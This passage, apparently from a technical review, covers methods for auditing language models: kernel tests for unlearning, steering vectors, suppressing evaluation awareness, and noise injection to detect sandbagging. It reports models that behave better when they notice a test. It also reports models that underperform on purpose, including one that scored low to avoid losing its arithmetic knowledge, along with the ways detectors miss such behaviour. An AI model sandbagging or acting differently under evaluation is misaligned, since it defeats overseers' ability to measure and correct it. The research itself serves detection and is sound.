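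The median heuristic can also fail when a model has many inputs. *Kernel Tuning* multiplies one kernel per input and finds the heuristic ineffective because of numerical instability. If each kernel gives a typical similarity of 0.61, the product over 100 inputs is about $2 \times 10^{-22}$, so different points have almost no similarity to each other.

To avoid relying on a single bandwidth, Albert and colleagues run an HSIC test at several bandwidths and combine the results. The combined test detects dependence if any of the individual tests does, and each individual test uses a stricter cut-off to keep the overall false-alarm rate at the chosen level. The stricter cut-offs reduce power somewhat compared with the best single bandwidth, but the auditor does not need to know in advance which bandwidth that is. *Conditional Distributional Treatment Effects* recommends the median as a baseline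 and a combined test over a range of bandwidths when there is enough computing power.

*Regularized f-Divergence Kernel Tests* (Ribero, Schrab and Gretton, 2026) applies this approach to unlearning. Its tests combine results over several bandwidths and regularisation strengths. They can also combine different measures of the difference between two distributions, because some differences are broad and others affect only a few outputs. Ribero's Google Research post, *New framework for auditing machine unlearning* (2026), describes choosing such settings by hand as error-prone.

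Choosing a better bandwidth does not help if the test measures the wrong thing. Ribero and colleagues report that ordinary two-sample tests, which look for any difference between two sets of outputs, flagged safely retrained models as unlearning failures. Two models trained on the same data can differ just because they used different batch sizes. The researchers therefore test whether the unlearned model is closer to a retrained model or to the original one. In their experiments, full retraining and the random-label method passed this test, while fine-tuning, pruning and Selective Synaptic Dampening failed. They used simplified versions of the unlearning methods, so the results do not rank the full versions. The test also needs a retrained model, whereas SDE was designed to work without one.

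The aggregated HSIC test cannot directly replace the score in SDE, because the test compares a real pairing with shuffled ones and the two halves of an image set have no real pairing. The test would report dependence at about its false-alarm rate, whether or not the model had trained on the images.

An auditor can instead repeat SDE at a range of widths, set as multiples of the typical distance between activations in the audited model, and use control sets of known status to check whether the test works at each width. If the verdict on the forgotten set differs between widths where the test works, the auditor should report the disagreement rather than pick the width that gives the preferred verdict. Kang and Seo (2026), in *DOMIC*, face a similar problem in choosing a shuffling scheme. Their test for changes in dependence has an exact guarantee against false alarms if they fix the scheme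 in advance, but they have not proved that the guarantee holds when the data determine the scheme.

Such a sweep takes little computing time once the activations are available. Zhang and colleagues scored 100 sets of 1,000 images in 22 seconds on one graphics card, using ResNet-18 activations with 512 values. Scoring the same sets at 20 widths would take a little over seven minutes.

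## Steering methods and steering audits on new models

Steering alters a model's behaviour while it runs, whereas probes, membership tests and kernel tests leave the model unchanged. Developers use steering to make a model more truthful or less sycophantic. Auditors use it to suppress or amplify a trait, such as the model's awareness of being tested, and see how its behaviour changes.

If the settings are wrong for a new model, steering may not change its behavior, and an auditor can easily mistake the lack of change for evidence that the trait doesn't matter.

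### How a steering vector works

The most common recipe, contrastive activation addition (CAA), starts from pairs of texts that differ in one trait. For sycophancy, a researcher might take a question with two answers, one that flatters the user and one that doesn't, and record the activation at some layer for each. With $N$ pairs, the steering vector is the average difference:

$$v = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(h_i^{+} - h_i^{-}\right).$$

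While the model writes a reply, the researcher adds a multiple of this vector to the activations at the same layer:

$$h' = h + \alpha v .$$

A positive coefficient $\alpha$ pushes the model towards the trait and a negative one pushes it away. The arithmetic is the same as for a difference-of-means probe, but the auditor changes the activations instead of reading them.

The coefficient means little by itself, because activations differ in size between models and between layers. A vector of length 8 is 40% of an activation of length 20 and 4% of one of length 200. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, therefore reports strength as a ratio,

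$$\eta = \frac{|\alpha|\,\lVert v\rVert}{r},$$

where $r$ is the average length of an unsteered activation at that layer.

Published ranges for the coefficient often lack this conversion. In a 2024 study of feature steering, Anthropic found a "sweet spot" between −5 and 5 for every feature it tested, and capabilities degraded significantly outside that range. There is no reason to expect the same numbers to work on a model whose activations have a different size.

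The best layer for steering also differs between models. Raj steered seven behaviours in four models and, for each behaviour, chose the layer where steering in both directions changed the answers most. These layers were between 35% and 52% of the way through Llama 2 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, but between 63% and 70% of the way through Qwen2.5 7B. Layer 13, the usual choice for Llama 2, is at about the same relative depth as layer 11 in the shallower Qwen model, six layers before the earliest one Raj selected there.

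Some traits can be steered in one model but not in another, even after tuning. Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026) built 36 steering vectors for writing styles in *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*. For each vector, they searched two layers and a range of coefficients, and kept the strongest effect that left the text coherent. Steering towards emojis worked well on Qwen2.5-7B but not on Llama-3.1-8B, and the opposite was true for onomatopoeia. Qwen's failures were more often incoherent text, which is easy to notice, while Llama more often wrote a normal reply without the requested style. They took the two layers from earlier work, so some of these traits might respond to steering at other layers.

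In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2025) looked for properties that predict whether a steering vector will work. Across 36 behaviours, steering was more reliable when the differences $h_i^{+}-h_i^{-}$ pointed in similar directions and when the positive and negative examples separated well along the vector. An auditor can calculate both properties before steering. But Braun tested only Llama 2 7B Chat, and later results on other models suggest that how closely the differences align is an imperfect predictor.

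### Choosing a coefficient under a capability limit

Strong steering may change the intended behaviour but also damage the model's abilities. Raj's method limits this damage by restricting the choice of coefficient before the final test. After fixing the layer, Raj tried eight nonzero coefficients between −2 and 2 and measured the change in accuracy on three benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning. Raj allowed a coefficient only if the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for this change stayed above the limit on all three. Raj then chose the allowed coefficient with the largest effect on behaviour and tested it unchanged on new questions.

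With four models, seven behaviours and two directions, there were 56 cases:

| Allowed loss of accuracy | Cases with a nonzero coefficient | Passed on new questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 percentage point | 24 | 9 (38%) |
| 3 percentage points | 55 | 40 (73%) |
| 5 percentage points | 56 | 43 (77%) |

The effects on behaviour carried over to the new data, where the average gain was 0.124, compared with 0.125 on the tuning data. Most failures came from the capability check. Raj notes that some failures at the strictest limit may reflect wide confidence intervals rather than real damage.

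The limit also protects only the abilities that the auditor measures. At the 3-point limit, accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, fell by an average of 10 percentage points. This estimate is rough, since it uses 64 problems and only 14 of the 56 cases showed a clear drop. The drop matters for audits because worse reasoning alone might stop a steered model from carrying out a harmful plan.

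Tuning on multiple-choice questions can mislead too. Raj had a language model score free-text replies for hallucination from 0 to 4. Unsteered replies averaged 1.86, and steering in either direction raised the average to about 2.08. An auditor who relied on the multiple-choice results would have expected negative steering to reduce hallucination.

### DoLa and the search that did not rescue it

*Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) is the most extensive test of steering across model families. It tests three methods on up to 36 models from 14 families, ranging from 1.5 billion to 70 billion parameters.

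One of the three, DoLa, aims to make a model more factual by changing how it computes its output. Applying the model's final output step to an earlier layer gives the token probabilities the model would produce if it stopped there. DoLa is based on the assumption that factual knowledge builds up gradually through the later layers, so a token whose probability has risen a lot since an earlier layer should be more likely to be correct.

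At each step, DoLa compares the last layer $L$ with the earlier layer $P$ whose probabilities differ most from it. It then scores each token $x$ by the ratio

$$\log\frac{q_L(x)}{q_P(x)},$$

where $q$ is the probability at each layer. The user chooses two settings. The bucket is the range of layers from which DoLa may pick $P$. The other setting, also written $\alpha$, discards tokens that the last layer considers unlikely. At $\alpha = 0.1$, DoLa drops any token with less than a tenth of the probability of the likeliest one.

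Suppose the last layer gives a wrong answer a probability of 0.40 and the right answer 0.30, while an earlier layer gives the wrong answer 0.30 and the right answer 0.05. Dividing the last layer's probabilities by the earlier layer's gives 1.3 for the wrong answer and 6 for the right one, so DoLa switches to the right answer. If the earlier layer had given both answers a probability of 0.001, the ratios would be 400 and 300, and DoLa would still choose the wrong answer.

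Da Silva and colleagues ran DoLa on ten models, although its developers had reported results only for the first Llama family. One of the tests was TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Its MC1 score is the share of questions on which the model gives the single correct option the highest probability. These are the results for seven of the models at their best settings:

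| Model | MC1 without DoLa | MC1 with DoLa |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 7B | 0.26 | 0.32 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.23 | 0.26 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| OLMo 7B | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Qwen 2 72B | 0.44 | 0.39 |

On FACTOR, another test of factual accuracy, Llama 7B improved from 58% to 63%. No other model gained more than about one point, and Pythia fell from 51% to 48%.

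Changing the settings did not make DoLa effective. For each model, Da Silva and colleagues tried four buckets and then six values of $\alpha$ in the best bucket. They kept the highest score on the test questions themselves, which favours DoLa. On Qwen 2 72B, the scores still ranged from 0.28 to 0.39, below the unsteered model's 0.44. They did not try every combination of bucket and $\alpha$, but the results were similar across buckets.

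The reason seems to be that DoLa's assumption is false for most of these models. Da Silva and colleagues found that the probabilities of correct and incorrect answers both stayed low through the earlier layers and then rose sharply at the same layer. An earlier layer therefore gives little information about which answer is right, as in the example with ratios of 400 and 300, so choosing a different earlier layer doesn't help.

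The settings did matter on Llama 7B, where DoLa worked. With the developers' $\alpha$ of 0.1, the model's MC1 score was 0.25, no better than without DoLa. The score improved only at $\alpha = 0$.

This didn't show up in DoLa's original evaluation because the scoring added up the raw ratios without first turning them back into probabilities, which can favour longer answers. With this scoring, DoLa appears to raise OLMo's MC1 from 0.25 to 0.31. But Da Silva and colleagues got 0.34 from OLMo without DoLa, by adding only a constant that rewards length. An auditor who reused the original scoring on OLMo would have reported an effect of the scoring rule as an improvement in truthfulness.

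### Function vectors and task vectors

The other two methods, function vectors and task vectors, are meant to replace the examples in a prompt with a single vector. Given a few pairs such as "hot, cold" and "tall, short", a language model can infer that the task is to name opposites. With the vector, the model should perform the same task without seeing the pairs.

To build a function vector, researchers measure how much each attention head, a component that moves information between tokens, contributes to a task. They then average each head's output over many prompts and add up the averages for the top $n$ heads. They choose $n$, the layer at which to add the vector, and a multiplier for its strength. To use a task vector, researchers copy the activation at one layer from a prompt with examples and substitute it for the activation from a prompt without examples. They choose only the layer.

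Da Silva and colleagues used eleven tasks, including opposites, past tenses, capital cities and translation. For each pairing of a model and a task, they compared the steered accuracy with the accuracy the model reached when it saw five examples:

| Method | Reached half of the five-example accuracy | Reached 90% of it |
|---|---|---|
| Function vectors, default settings | 47% of pairings | 20% |
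| Function vectors, after a search | 76% | 52% |
| Task vectors, best layer | 69% | 35% |

The default settings thus caused many of the failures. On the capital-cities task, GPT-J, which the method's developers had studied closely, nearly reached its best performance with a function vector from 2 of its 448 heads. On Mistral 7B v0.3, function vectors for the same task had no effect until they included 128 heads, and they kept improving up to 512. An auditor who copied the GPT-J setting would have concluded that Mistral could not be steered on this task.

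But even after the search, a quarter of the pairings didn't reach half of the five-example accuracy. The true share of failures is probably somewhat higher, because the researchers picked the best settings using the test questions. They compared the models' depth, width, vocabulary and type of attention, among other features, and found no pattern that explained which models responded. So an auditor can't tell from a model's specifications whether the method will work.

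These failures were easy to see because every question had a known answer. Steering in a safety audit usually has no such check.

### Suppressing evaluation awareness

In its system card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reports that the model mentions being evaluated significantly more often than earlier models did, although the effect on its behaviour has so far been modest.

Auditors can use steering to investigate that effect. They build a vector from prompts that suggest a test and prompts that suggest real use, steer the model towards the real-use side, and repeat the safety tests. If misconduct increases, the earlier good behaviour may have depended on the model recognising the test.

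*Tim Hua's Shortform* describes how Anthropic steered Claude Sonnet 4.5. The researchers used contrasting prompts that presented a scenario as real or as fiction, as well as features from a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations down into many separate components. Steering reduced how often the model mentioned being tested and sometimes increased the rate of misaligned responses.

To conclude that awareness had been holding back the misconduct, an auditor needs to know that the vector removes awareness and doesn't change the behaviour in some other way. Checking that it removes awareness calls for a positive control, like the one in *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models To Act Like They Are Deployed*. The paper trained a model to write Python type hints (notes about the kind of data the code handles) during evaluations but not in ordinary use. Steering made the model act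 during an evaluation as it would in deployment, and the researchers could verify this because they had trained in the difference themselves. An auditor of someone else's model has no known difference to check against.

The Model Transparency Team at the UK AI Security Institute repeated Anthropic's approach on GLM-5, an open-weight model, using a test in which the model has an opportunity to blackmail someone. According to gentic.news, an AI news site, vectors with unrelated meanings, including one about where to place things on a shelf, changed the model's behaviour as much as the vectors for evaluation awareness did. If such a vector can change the rate of blackmail, a change in that rate after steering against evaluation awareness is not good evidence about awareness.

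The direction of the effect can also differ between models. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* (2025) describes steering several open-weight models towards and away from awareness of being tested. The effects on harmful compliance and stereotyping varied in size and direction between models. An auditor who finds that suppressing test awareness increases harmful compliance in one model therefore cannot assume that it will do so in another.

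Even the choice of contrasting prompts can affect what a steering vector captures. *Steering towards "automated grading" degrades alignment* describes a vector built from 270 pairs of prompts, each contrasting an automated grader with a human evaluator. Steering a model towards the automated grader made its behaviour worse, whereas the usual worry is that models behave better when they detect a test. Both prompts in each pair describe an evaluation, so this vector captures something narrower than evaluation awareness.

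### Sweeps over layers and strengths

Scaling a steering vector to a model's activations doesn't give it the same effect in every model. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, built vectors from the same 16 prompt pairs as the type-hint study. They scaled each vector so that a strength of 1 matched the average size of the activations at that layer, and tried strengths from −1 to 1 at a range of layers. A language model rated each reply from 0 to 3 on how clearly it showed awareness of being tested.

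| Model | Layers in the sweep | Largest rise in the average score |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0 to 32 | about 1.5 |
| Olmo3-7B | 0 to 28 | about 0.7 |
| Olmo3-32B | 22 to 40 | about 0.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0 to 62 | irregular, with many empty replies |

The small effect on Olmo3-32B may be partly due to the narrower range of layers, since a better layer could lie outside that range. On Qwen3-32B, Heidari and colleagues excluded the settings that produced empty replies. An auditor who kept those settings could wrongly conclude that steering had suppressed awareness, because a judge would presumably find none in an empty reply.

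Steering the other way, towards ordinary use, had little visible effect. At least 93.9% of each model's unsteered replies already scored 0, so there was almost nothing to reduce. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* similarly describes near-zero rates of spoken awareness in most open-weight models. On such models, an auditor can't verify a vector by looking for fewer mentions of tests. Amplifying awareness first is a more informative check, although a vector that works in one direction may not work in the other.

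Steering can also make a model's reasoning more open. In *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Nguyen, Cox and colleagues (2026) gave models multiple-choice questions with a misleading cue, such as a claim that a Stanford professor favours a particular wrong answer. They then steered the models towards mentioning the cue in their written reasoning.

On Gemma-3 12B, steering raised the share of replies that mentioned the Stanford cue from 62% to 89% on MMLU and by 6 to 10 percentage points on two other benchmarks. On Gemma-3 4B, from the same family, the effect was close to zero on all three. On Qwen-3.5 9B, it was close to zero on two and slightly positive on the third.

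Nguyen and colleagues chose the layer where a probe best predicted whether the model would mention the cue. But when they compared four cues on one benchmark, the probe's AUROC had no relationship with the effect of steering in any of the models. Choosing a layer by how well a probe predicts a trait there may therefore lead to a poor choice for steering that trait.

The researchers also added vectors of the same three lengths, 2.5, 5 and 7.5, to all three models. The effects were similar across these lengths, but the lengths cover only a threefold range, and activation sizes can differ by more than that. The result on Gemma-3 4B therefore doesn't show whether steering is ineffective on that model or the vectors were too short. The researchers knew which cue they had planted, but an auditor using the method to look for unknown influences on Gemma-3 4B would have seen only ordinary reasoning.

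### Comparison directions in SteerCheck

Researchers usually test whether a steering vector acts through its intended meaning by comparing it with random vectors of the same length. *STEERCHECK* (Luo, Liang and Xuan, 2026) examined how much this comparison can establish, using tests and thresholds that the researchers fixed before seeing the results.

Vectors of equal length can disturb a model by very different amounts, so SteerCheck matches them by their effect on unrelated text. For each direction $v$, it searches for the coefficient $c$ that gives a set value of

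$$\kappa = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\text{KL}\big(p(\cdot\mid x)\,\Vert\,p_{cv}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\right],$$

where $x$ is a neutral prompt, and $p$ and $p_{cv}$ are the model's next-token probabilities without and with steering. The Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL) is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical. If a model moves from an even choice between two tokens to 71% against 29%, the KL is about 0.1, which is the value Luo and colleagues used. The search never looks at the behaviour under test, so it can't favour one direction over another.

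The KL value is itself a setting. In an earlier sweep of 2,196 points, Luo and colleagues found no value that every kind of direction could reach. At a KL of 0.00001, 20% to 30% of the directions from one family reached the target, and no direction from any other family did. At the later value of about 0.1, every direction in the main audit could be matched.

That audit tested a CAA vector against sycophancy at layer 28 of Qwen3-14B, with three families of 320 comparison directions:

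- Random directions drawn from the whole activation space.
- Random directions within the eight dimensions along which the activations vary most.
- Sign-randomised directions, which use the same prompt pairs as the real vector but swap the two halves of each pair at random.

The number of comparison directions also mattered. If $k$ of $B$ directions have at least as large an effect as the real vector, the p-value is $(k+1)/(B+1)$. Luo and colleagues began with $B = 100$. After they corrected for the three families, the smallest possible p-value was $3/101$, or about 0.03. Their threshold was 0.01, so no vector could have passed, however well it worked. They then ran a power check on artificial data, which required at least a 90% chance of detecting a real effect. With 199 directions the chance was 88.7%, so they stopped. With 299 it was 94.7%, and they settled on 320.

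The real vector had a larger average effect than every direction in the first two families. In the third, four sign-randomised directions had a larger average effect than the vector, which gave a p-value of 0.016, so the vector failed that comparison. In all three families, it also failed an additional requirement about the items where steering helped least. Luo and colleagues had not measured the power of that requirement, so this failure is only weak evidence that the vector was not specific.

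All four directions that beat the real vector were close to it, with cosine similarities between 0.80 and 0.93. Swapping the halves of the pairs doesn't remove what they have in common. Suppose each pair's difference has a length of 3 along a shared direction and a length of 4 along a direction of its own. Randomising the signs shrinks both parts by about the same factor, so the resulting vector typically has a cosine of around 0.5 with the original, positive or negative. Adding more pairs doesn't change this. In the audit, a quarter of the sign-randomised directions were partial copies of the real vector, with cosines above 0.5.

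Ordinary random directions have the opposite weakness, because they are nearly perpendicular to the real vector and easy to beat. Luo and colleagues grouped all 960 comparison directions by their similarity to it:

| Cosine with the real vector | Average effect, as a share of the real vector's |
|---|---|
| 0.00 | 29% |
| 0.12 | 54% |
| 0.30 | 73% |
| 0.49 | 85% |
| 0.90 | 97% |

A direction that barely resembles the real vector can therefore produce most of its effect. If a steering vector has a larger effect than random vectors, this shows that its direction matters, but does not show that it isolates one concept. Directions whose cosine similarity to the real vector was near zero also produced more than a quarter of its effect, which is consistent with the report that unrelated vectors changed GLM-5's behaviour. These figures come from one behaviour at one layer of one model.

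Raj ran similar controls and got a cleaner result. The average gain was 0.124 for the real vectors and close to zero for random, label-shuffled and KL-matched ones. Raj's averaging may partly explain why the result was cleaner. The auditor steers towards a behaviour in half of the 56 cases and away from it in the other half. If random steering raises the score in both halves, the rise counts as a gain in one and a loss in the other, and the two largely cancel out. Sign-randomised vectors also average out, because they are as likely to point against the real vector as along it. An average near zero therefore doesn't show that the individual control vectors had no effect.

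### Positive controls on Qwen and DeepSeek

Luo and colleagues later ran two controls on Qwen3-14B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite to check that the test could be passed, since a failed comparison would otherwise mean little. The main positive control steered the model from English into French, a large and easily measured change. They expected a weaker result from the other, which steered the model away from toxic text. They chose the layer separately for each combination and used 512 test items and 999 directions per family.

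| Model and control | Layer | Average effect | 26th-lowest effect of 512 | Full test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, French | 20 | 12.5 | 7.17 | passed |
| Qwen, detoxification | 28 | 1.12 | −0.29 | did not pass |
| DeepSeek, French | 24 | 1.23 | 0.53 | passed |
| DeepSeek, detoxification | 18 | 2.65 | 0.61 | passed |

The French control shows that a strong effect can pass the test in both model families. The detoxification control is closer to what a safety auditor would look for, and it passed only on DeepSeek. A negative result on Qwen therefore may not mean that a trait is absent, because the procedure may be less sensitive on that model, at least at the layer chosen. An auditor who validated the procedure with detoxification only on DeepSeek could miss this.

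Agreement among the prompt pairs did not predict this. Luo and colleagues measured it before steering, and the scores for detoxification were almost the same, 0.403 on Qwen and 0.402 on DeepSeek. Braun found that agreement predicts steering success across behaviours in one model, but it may not help to compare two models.

The three passes also depend on the assumption that, if the trait had no effect, either half of a pair would be equally likely to come out ahead. When Luo and colleagues allowed for slightly uneven odds, none of the three still passed.

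Before running these controls, Luo and colleagues tested steering against sycophancy on new questions, with Gemma-3-27B as a third model. The steering vector still shifted Qwen's preference towards the correct answer. It did not pass the test on DeepSeek, and it shifted Gemma's preference away from the correct answer. The share of correct answers did not reliably improve in any of the three models.

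A further test showed that a vector can raise the intended score for the wrong reason. Luo and colleagues wrote two prompts for each of 64 facts, one in which the user was wrong and one in which the user was right. They scored Qwen and DeepSeek in two ways, which gave four results. In all four, steering raised the score for correcting a user who was wrong. But in three, it also lowered the score when the user was right, which suggests that the vector made the model more inclined to disagree with anyone. An auditor who tested only mistaken users would have counted all four as successes.

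Human raters also read the models' free-text replies to these prompts. When the user was wrong, steering increased the number of replies that stated the correct fact by 11 out of 64 on DeepSeek but only 1 out of 64 on Qwen. The vector had looked better on Qwen when Luo and colleagues scored fixed answers. They had planned to have a language model judge a much larger set of replies, but its agreement with the human raters fell below the standard they had set in advance.

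## Noise injection as a test for hidden capabilities

A model can score low on a test for dangerous capabilities because it is sandbagging, which means strategically underperforming in an evaluation on a task it can do. Auditors usually take a low score as a sign that the model is weak, so they can miss this. A model may sandbag because its developer arranged it or because the model itself treats a low score as useful. To study detection, researchers build sandbagging models by telling a model in its prompt to answer badly, or by training it to do badly unless the prompt contains a password. They can then give the password-locked model its password to see what it can really do.

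Noise injection tests for sandbagging without requiring knowledge of how the model hides its ability. The auditor adds random numbers to the model's weights, which steering leaves unchanged, and checks whether the damaged model scores higher than the original.

### The sweep and the improvement ratio

Tice, Kreer and colleagues (2024) introduced the test in *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models*. They reasoned that adding random noise should almost never greatly improve a model that isn't sandbagging. In a sandbagging model, the noise may disrupt whatever holds the score down before it destroys the underlying ability, so the score may rise before it falls.

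For each noise level $\sigma$, they drew a random number for every weight from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation $\sigma$, added it to the weight, and ran the benchmark. They raised $\sigma$ from 0 to 0.01 in steps of 0.0001 and repeated the sweep with five random seeds. The result of the test is the improvement ratio

$$\phi = \frac{m}{b},$$

where $b$ is the accuracy without noise and $m$ is the highest accuracy at any noise level. A model that rises from 40% to 60% has a ratio of 1.5.

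| Model and benchmark | How it sandbags | Ratio when honest | Ratio when sandbagging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, WMDP | prompt | 1.07 | 1.18 |
| Llama-3-8B, GSM8K | prompt | 1.14 | 1.80 |
| Mistral-7B, MMLU | prompt | 1.06 | 1.52 |
| Phi-3-mini, MMLU | prompt | 1.00 | 1.27 |
| Phi-3-medium, MMLU | prompt | 1.04 | 2.25 |
| Phi-3-medium, AI2 | prompt | 1.03 | 10.29 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, MMLU | prompt | 1.03 | 1.56 |
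| Mistral-7B, WMDP | password lock | 1.01 | 3.12 |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B, GSM8K | password lock | 1.00 | 5.00 |
| Mistral Large, GSM8K | incentive only | 1.08 | 1.52 |

WMDP covers hazardous knowledge, AI2 is a set of school science questions, and the other two cover general knowledge and school maths.

The Mistral Large case is the most realistic because nobody told the model to underperform. It was told to do its best, but then read in a note that the developers would remove its knowledge of arithmetic if it scored above 5%. It solved 66.6% of 30 problems. Two noised versions solved all 30, and their written reasoning no longer mentioned the incentive to underperform. If the model had an independent two-thirds chance of solving each problem, its chance of solving all 30 would be about 5 in a million, so luck is an unlikely explanation even after 500 attempts.

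### Noise levels on different models

By sweeping noise levels on the audited model itself, the auditor avoids having to copy a level from elsewhere. Copying would be risky because the best level differs between models. On MMLU, Tice and colleagues found that it was 0.0012 for Llama-3-8B and 0.0004 for Mistral-7B. An auditor who used steps of 0.001 to save time would start at two and a half times Mistral's best level.

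They also report a value of 0.0052 for the password-locked DeepSeek model on GSM8K. This looks like 13 times the Mistral value, but the two numbers may be on different scales. For locked models, the researchers did not add noise to each weight directly. They used low-rank adapters (LoRA), which change a weight matrix by adding the product of two thin matrices, and put the noise in the thin matrices. Their formula for converting between the two scales is

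$$\sigma_{\text{LoRA}} = \sqrt[4]{r}\,\sqrt{\sigma_{\text{direct}}},$$

where $r = 8$ is the number of columns in the first thin matrix. If 0.0052 is a LoRA value, the equivalent direct noise is $0.0052^2/\sqrt{8}$, or about 0.00001, which is a fortieth of the Mistral value. The paper does not give the scale. It does remark that locked models responded to a similar magnitude of noise as prompted ones, which points to the direct scale. An auditor who guessed wrong would be off by a factor of more than 500.

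The useful range of noise can also be narrow. *Can We Make an LLM Dumber, or Is It Just Playing Dumb?* (Gan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) added noise to an honest Qwen3.5-4B, scaled to the size of the weights in each matrix. As the noise increased, accuracy on multiple-choice questions moved by less than a percentage point and then collapsed, with no usable range in between. If a sandbagging model behaves similarly, a coarse sweep could skip from noise too weak to have an effect to noise that ruins the model's performance, and the auditor would see the same curve as for an honest model.

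### Why a fixed cut-off does not transfer

The improvement ratio uses the highest of many scores, and the highest of many scores is biased upwards. The sweep has 100 nonzero noise levels and five seeds, which makes 500 runs. Suppose that noise has no real effect on a model and that the 500 scores scatter independently, like scores on tests of $n$ random questions. The highest of 500 draws from a bell curve lies on average about 3.04 standard deviations above the mean, so the expected ratio is

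$$\mathbb{E}[\phi] \approx 1 + 3.04\sqrt{\frac{1-b}{b\,n}} .$$

With 100 questions, this gives about 1.3 for a model with 50% accuracy and about 1.5 for one with 25%. With 400 questions, the figures fall to about 1.15 and 1.26.

This idealised calculation overstates the problem for the sweep Tice and colleagues ran, in which honest models had ratios between 1.00 and 1.14. In real runs, the scores are far from 500 independent draws around the baseline, because the questions stay the same, weak noise changes few answers, and strong noise ruins the model. But the calculation does show that the ratio tends to be higher on short tests and for models with low starting scores, even if they have no hidden capabilities. A cut-off that suits a strong model on a long benchmark may therefore raise false alarms for a weak model on a short one.

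An auditor can remove most of this bias by retesting the highest-scoring noised model on new questions. If the gain was luck, it should mostly disappear.

The ratio also has an upper limit, because accuracy cannot exceed 100%. A ratio of 10.3 is possible only if the starting accuracy is below 10%. The researchers told the Phi-3 models to get the "vast majority" of questions wrong, but asked Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B to miss about three quarters. Part of the gap between 10.3 for Phi-3-medium and 1.18 for Llama-3-8B may therefore come from the prompts rather than the models' sensitivity to noise.

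A high ratio does not show how much ability the noise uncovered. A ratio of 10.3 could mean a rise from 8% to 82%, which would be close to full recovery, or a rise from 2.4% to 25%, the score expected from random guessing on four-option questions. Either starting score would already look suspicious, since a model usually has to know the answers to score that far below guessing.

### The classifier and held-out models

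Tice and colleagues describe the signal as "model-agnostic". Their main evidence is a classifier that predicts from the improvement ratio alone whether a model is sandbagging. They trained it on all models but one, tested it on the remaining model, and repeated this for each model. Its accuracy averaged 96%, ranging from 90% on Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-small to 100% on four others, including both locked models.

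The pattern carries over between model families in these experiments. But a linear classifier, which amounts to a single cut-off when given one number, was right only 87% of the time. The more flexible classifier can combine several cut-offs, which may be specific to the models and benchmarks in the set. The perfect result for Llama-3.1-70B also rests on just six measurements.

The larger problem is the choice of examples. Most of the sandbagging models had a prompt telling them to underperform, so the classifier mainly learned what ratios such prompts produce. The honest examples were the same models when they were not sandbagging. The set included no honest models that were simply weak and scored as low as the sandbaggers, though auditors most need to tell those two groups apart. The honest and sandbagging ratios were already close on Llama-3-8B, at 1.14 for the honest model on GSM8K and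 1.18 for the sandbagging model on WMDP.

### The auditing game

In December 2025, the UK AI Security Institute and partners at FAR.AI and Anthropic published a much harder test in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025). A red team of researchers trained five models, and a blue team had to work out which of them were sandbagging and on which tasks, without knowing how many sandbaggers there were.

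Two of the five models were password-locked versions of Llama-3.3-70B. Cedar underperformed on a wide range of tasks, and Oak only on a set of hacking exercises. The red team trained both to imitate the much weaker Llama-3.1-8B, so their mistakes looked like those of a real small model. The other three models were harmless, but two had odd habits meant to attract suspicion, such as switching languages or overusing double negatives. The last was a copy of Llama-3.1-8B with extra layers that did nothing, which made it look like a large model that performed poorly.

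In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours and could read transcripts, try different prompts and use probes, but could not train the models. It classified one of the five models correctly. It accused all three harmless models and wrote that Cedar was the only model that should be deployed. In the second phase, the team had another 80 hours and could train the models. Training on a single correct answer raised Cedar's scores so much that the team identified it, but the team still classified only two of the five models correctly.

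The time limits affected the choice of settings throughout. The blue team tried many system prompts, including Bible verses, and looked for suspicious gains, but it could not run each combination of model, task and prompt often enough to tell real gains from chance. Harmless models also varied in which prompts they responded to, so comparing them with the trusted reference model was misleading. In the second phase, the team ran out of time before it could train any model on the hacking exercises. A later analysis showed that one correct example would have raised Oak's score on these exercises from 28% to 64%.

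The probes did better than the blue team realised. They gave Cedar higher deception scores across many tasks, but the team did not trust them enough to act on this. It had no time to search all layers, so it read the final layer and one "middle" layer. The middle layer was layer 32 for most models, 40% of the way through Llama-3.3-70B, but layer 22 of 32 (69%) for the reference model. The team also set its baseline for normal scores with a handful of simple conversations, which made one harmless model look deceptive. That false alarm went away when the researchers later used a larger, more varied set.

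The blue team checked its probes effectively by telling each model to sandbag and seeing whether the probe score rose. The score did not rise on Oak, so the team ignored the probes for that model instead of taking low scores as a sign of honesty.

### Low-rank noise on Cedar and Oak

The blue team did not use noise injection during the game. Taylor and colleagues tried it afterwards, when they already knew which models were sandbagging. They used low-rank noise and first checked it on models prompted to sandbag. It reproduced the original effect in those models, with a typical ratio of about 2.

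The effect was much weaker on the two trained sandbaggers. The average ratio was 1.094 on tasks where the models were sandbagging and 1.038 on tasks where they performed well. The difference was statistically significant but too inconsistent to use. The average for sandbagged tasks is also lower than the 1.14 that an honest Llama-3-8B reached on GSM8K in the earlier study, so a cut-off high enough to avoid flagging that honest model would miss a typical case of sandbagging.

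Part of the reason is that these models had less to gain. The password shows how high the ratio would be if noise restored the hidden ability in full:

| Model and task | Accuracy without password | Accuracy with password | Ratio at full recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar, BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning) | 75% | 90% | 1.20 |
| Cedar, GPQA Diamond (science) | 37% | 45% | 1.22 |
| Cedar, tic-tac-toe | 59% | 96% | 1.63 |
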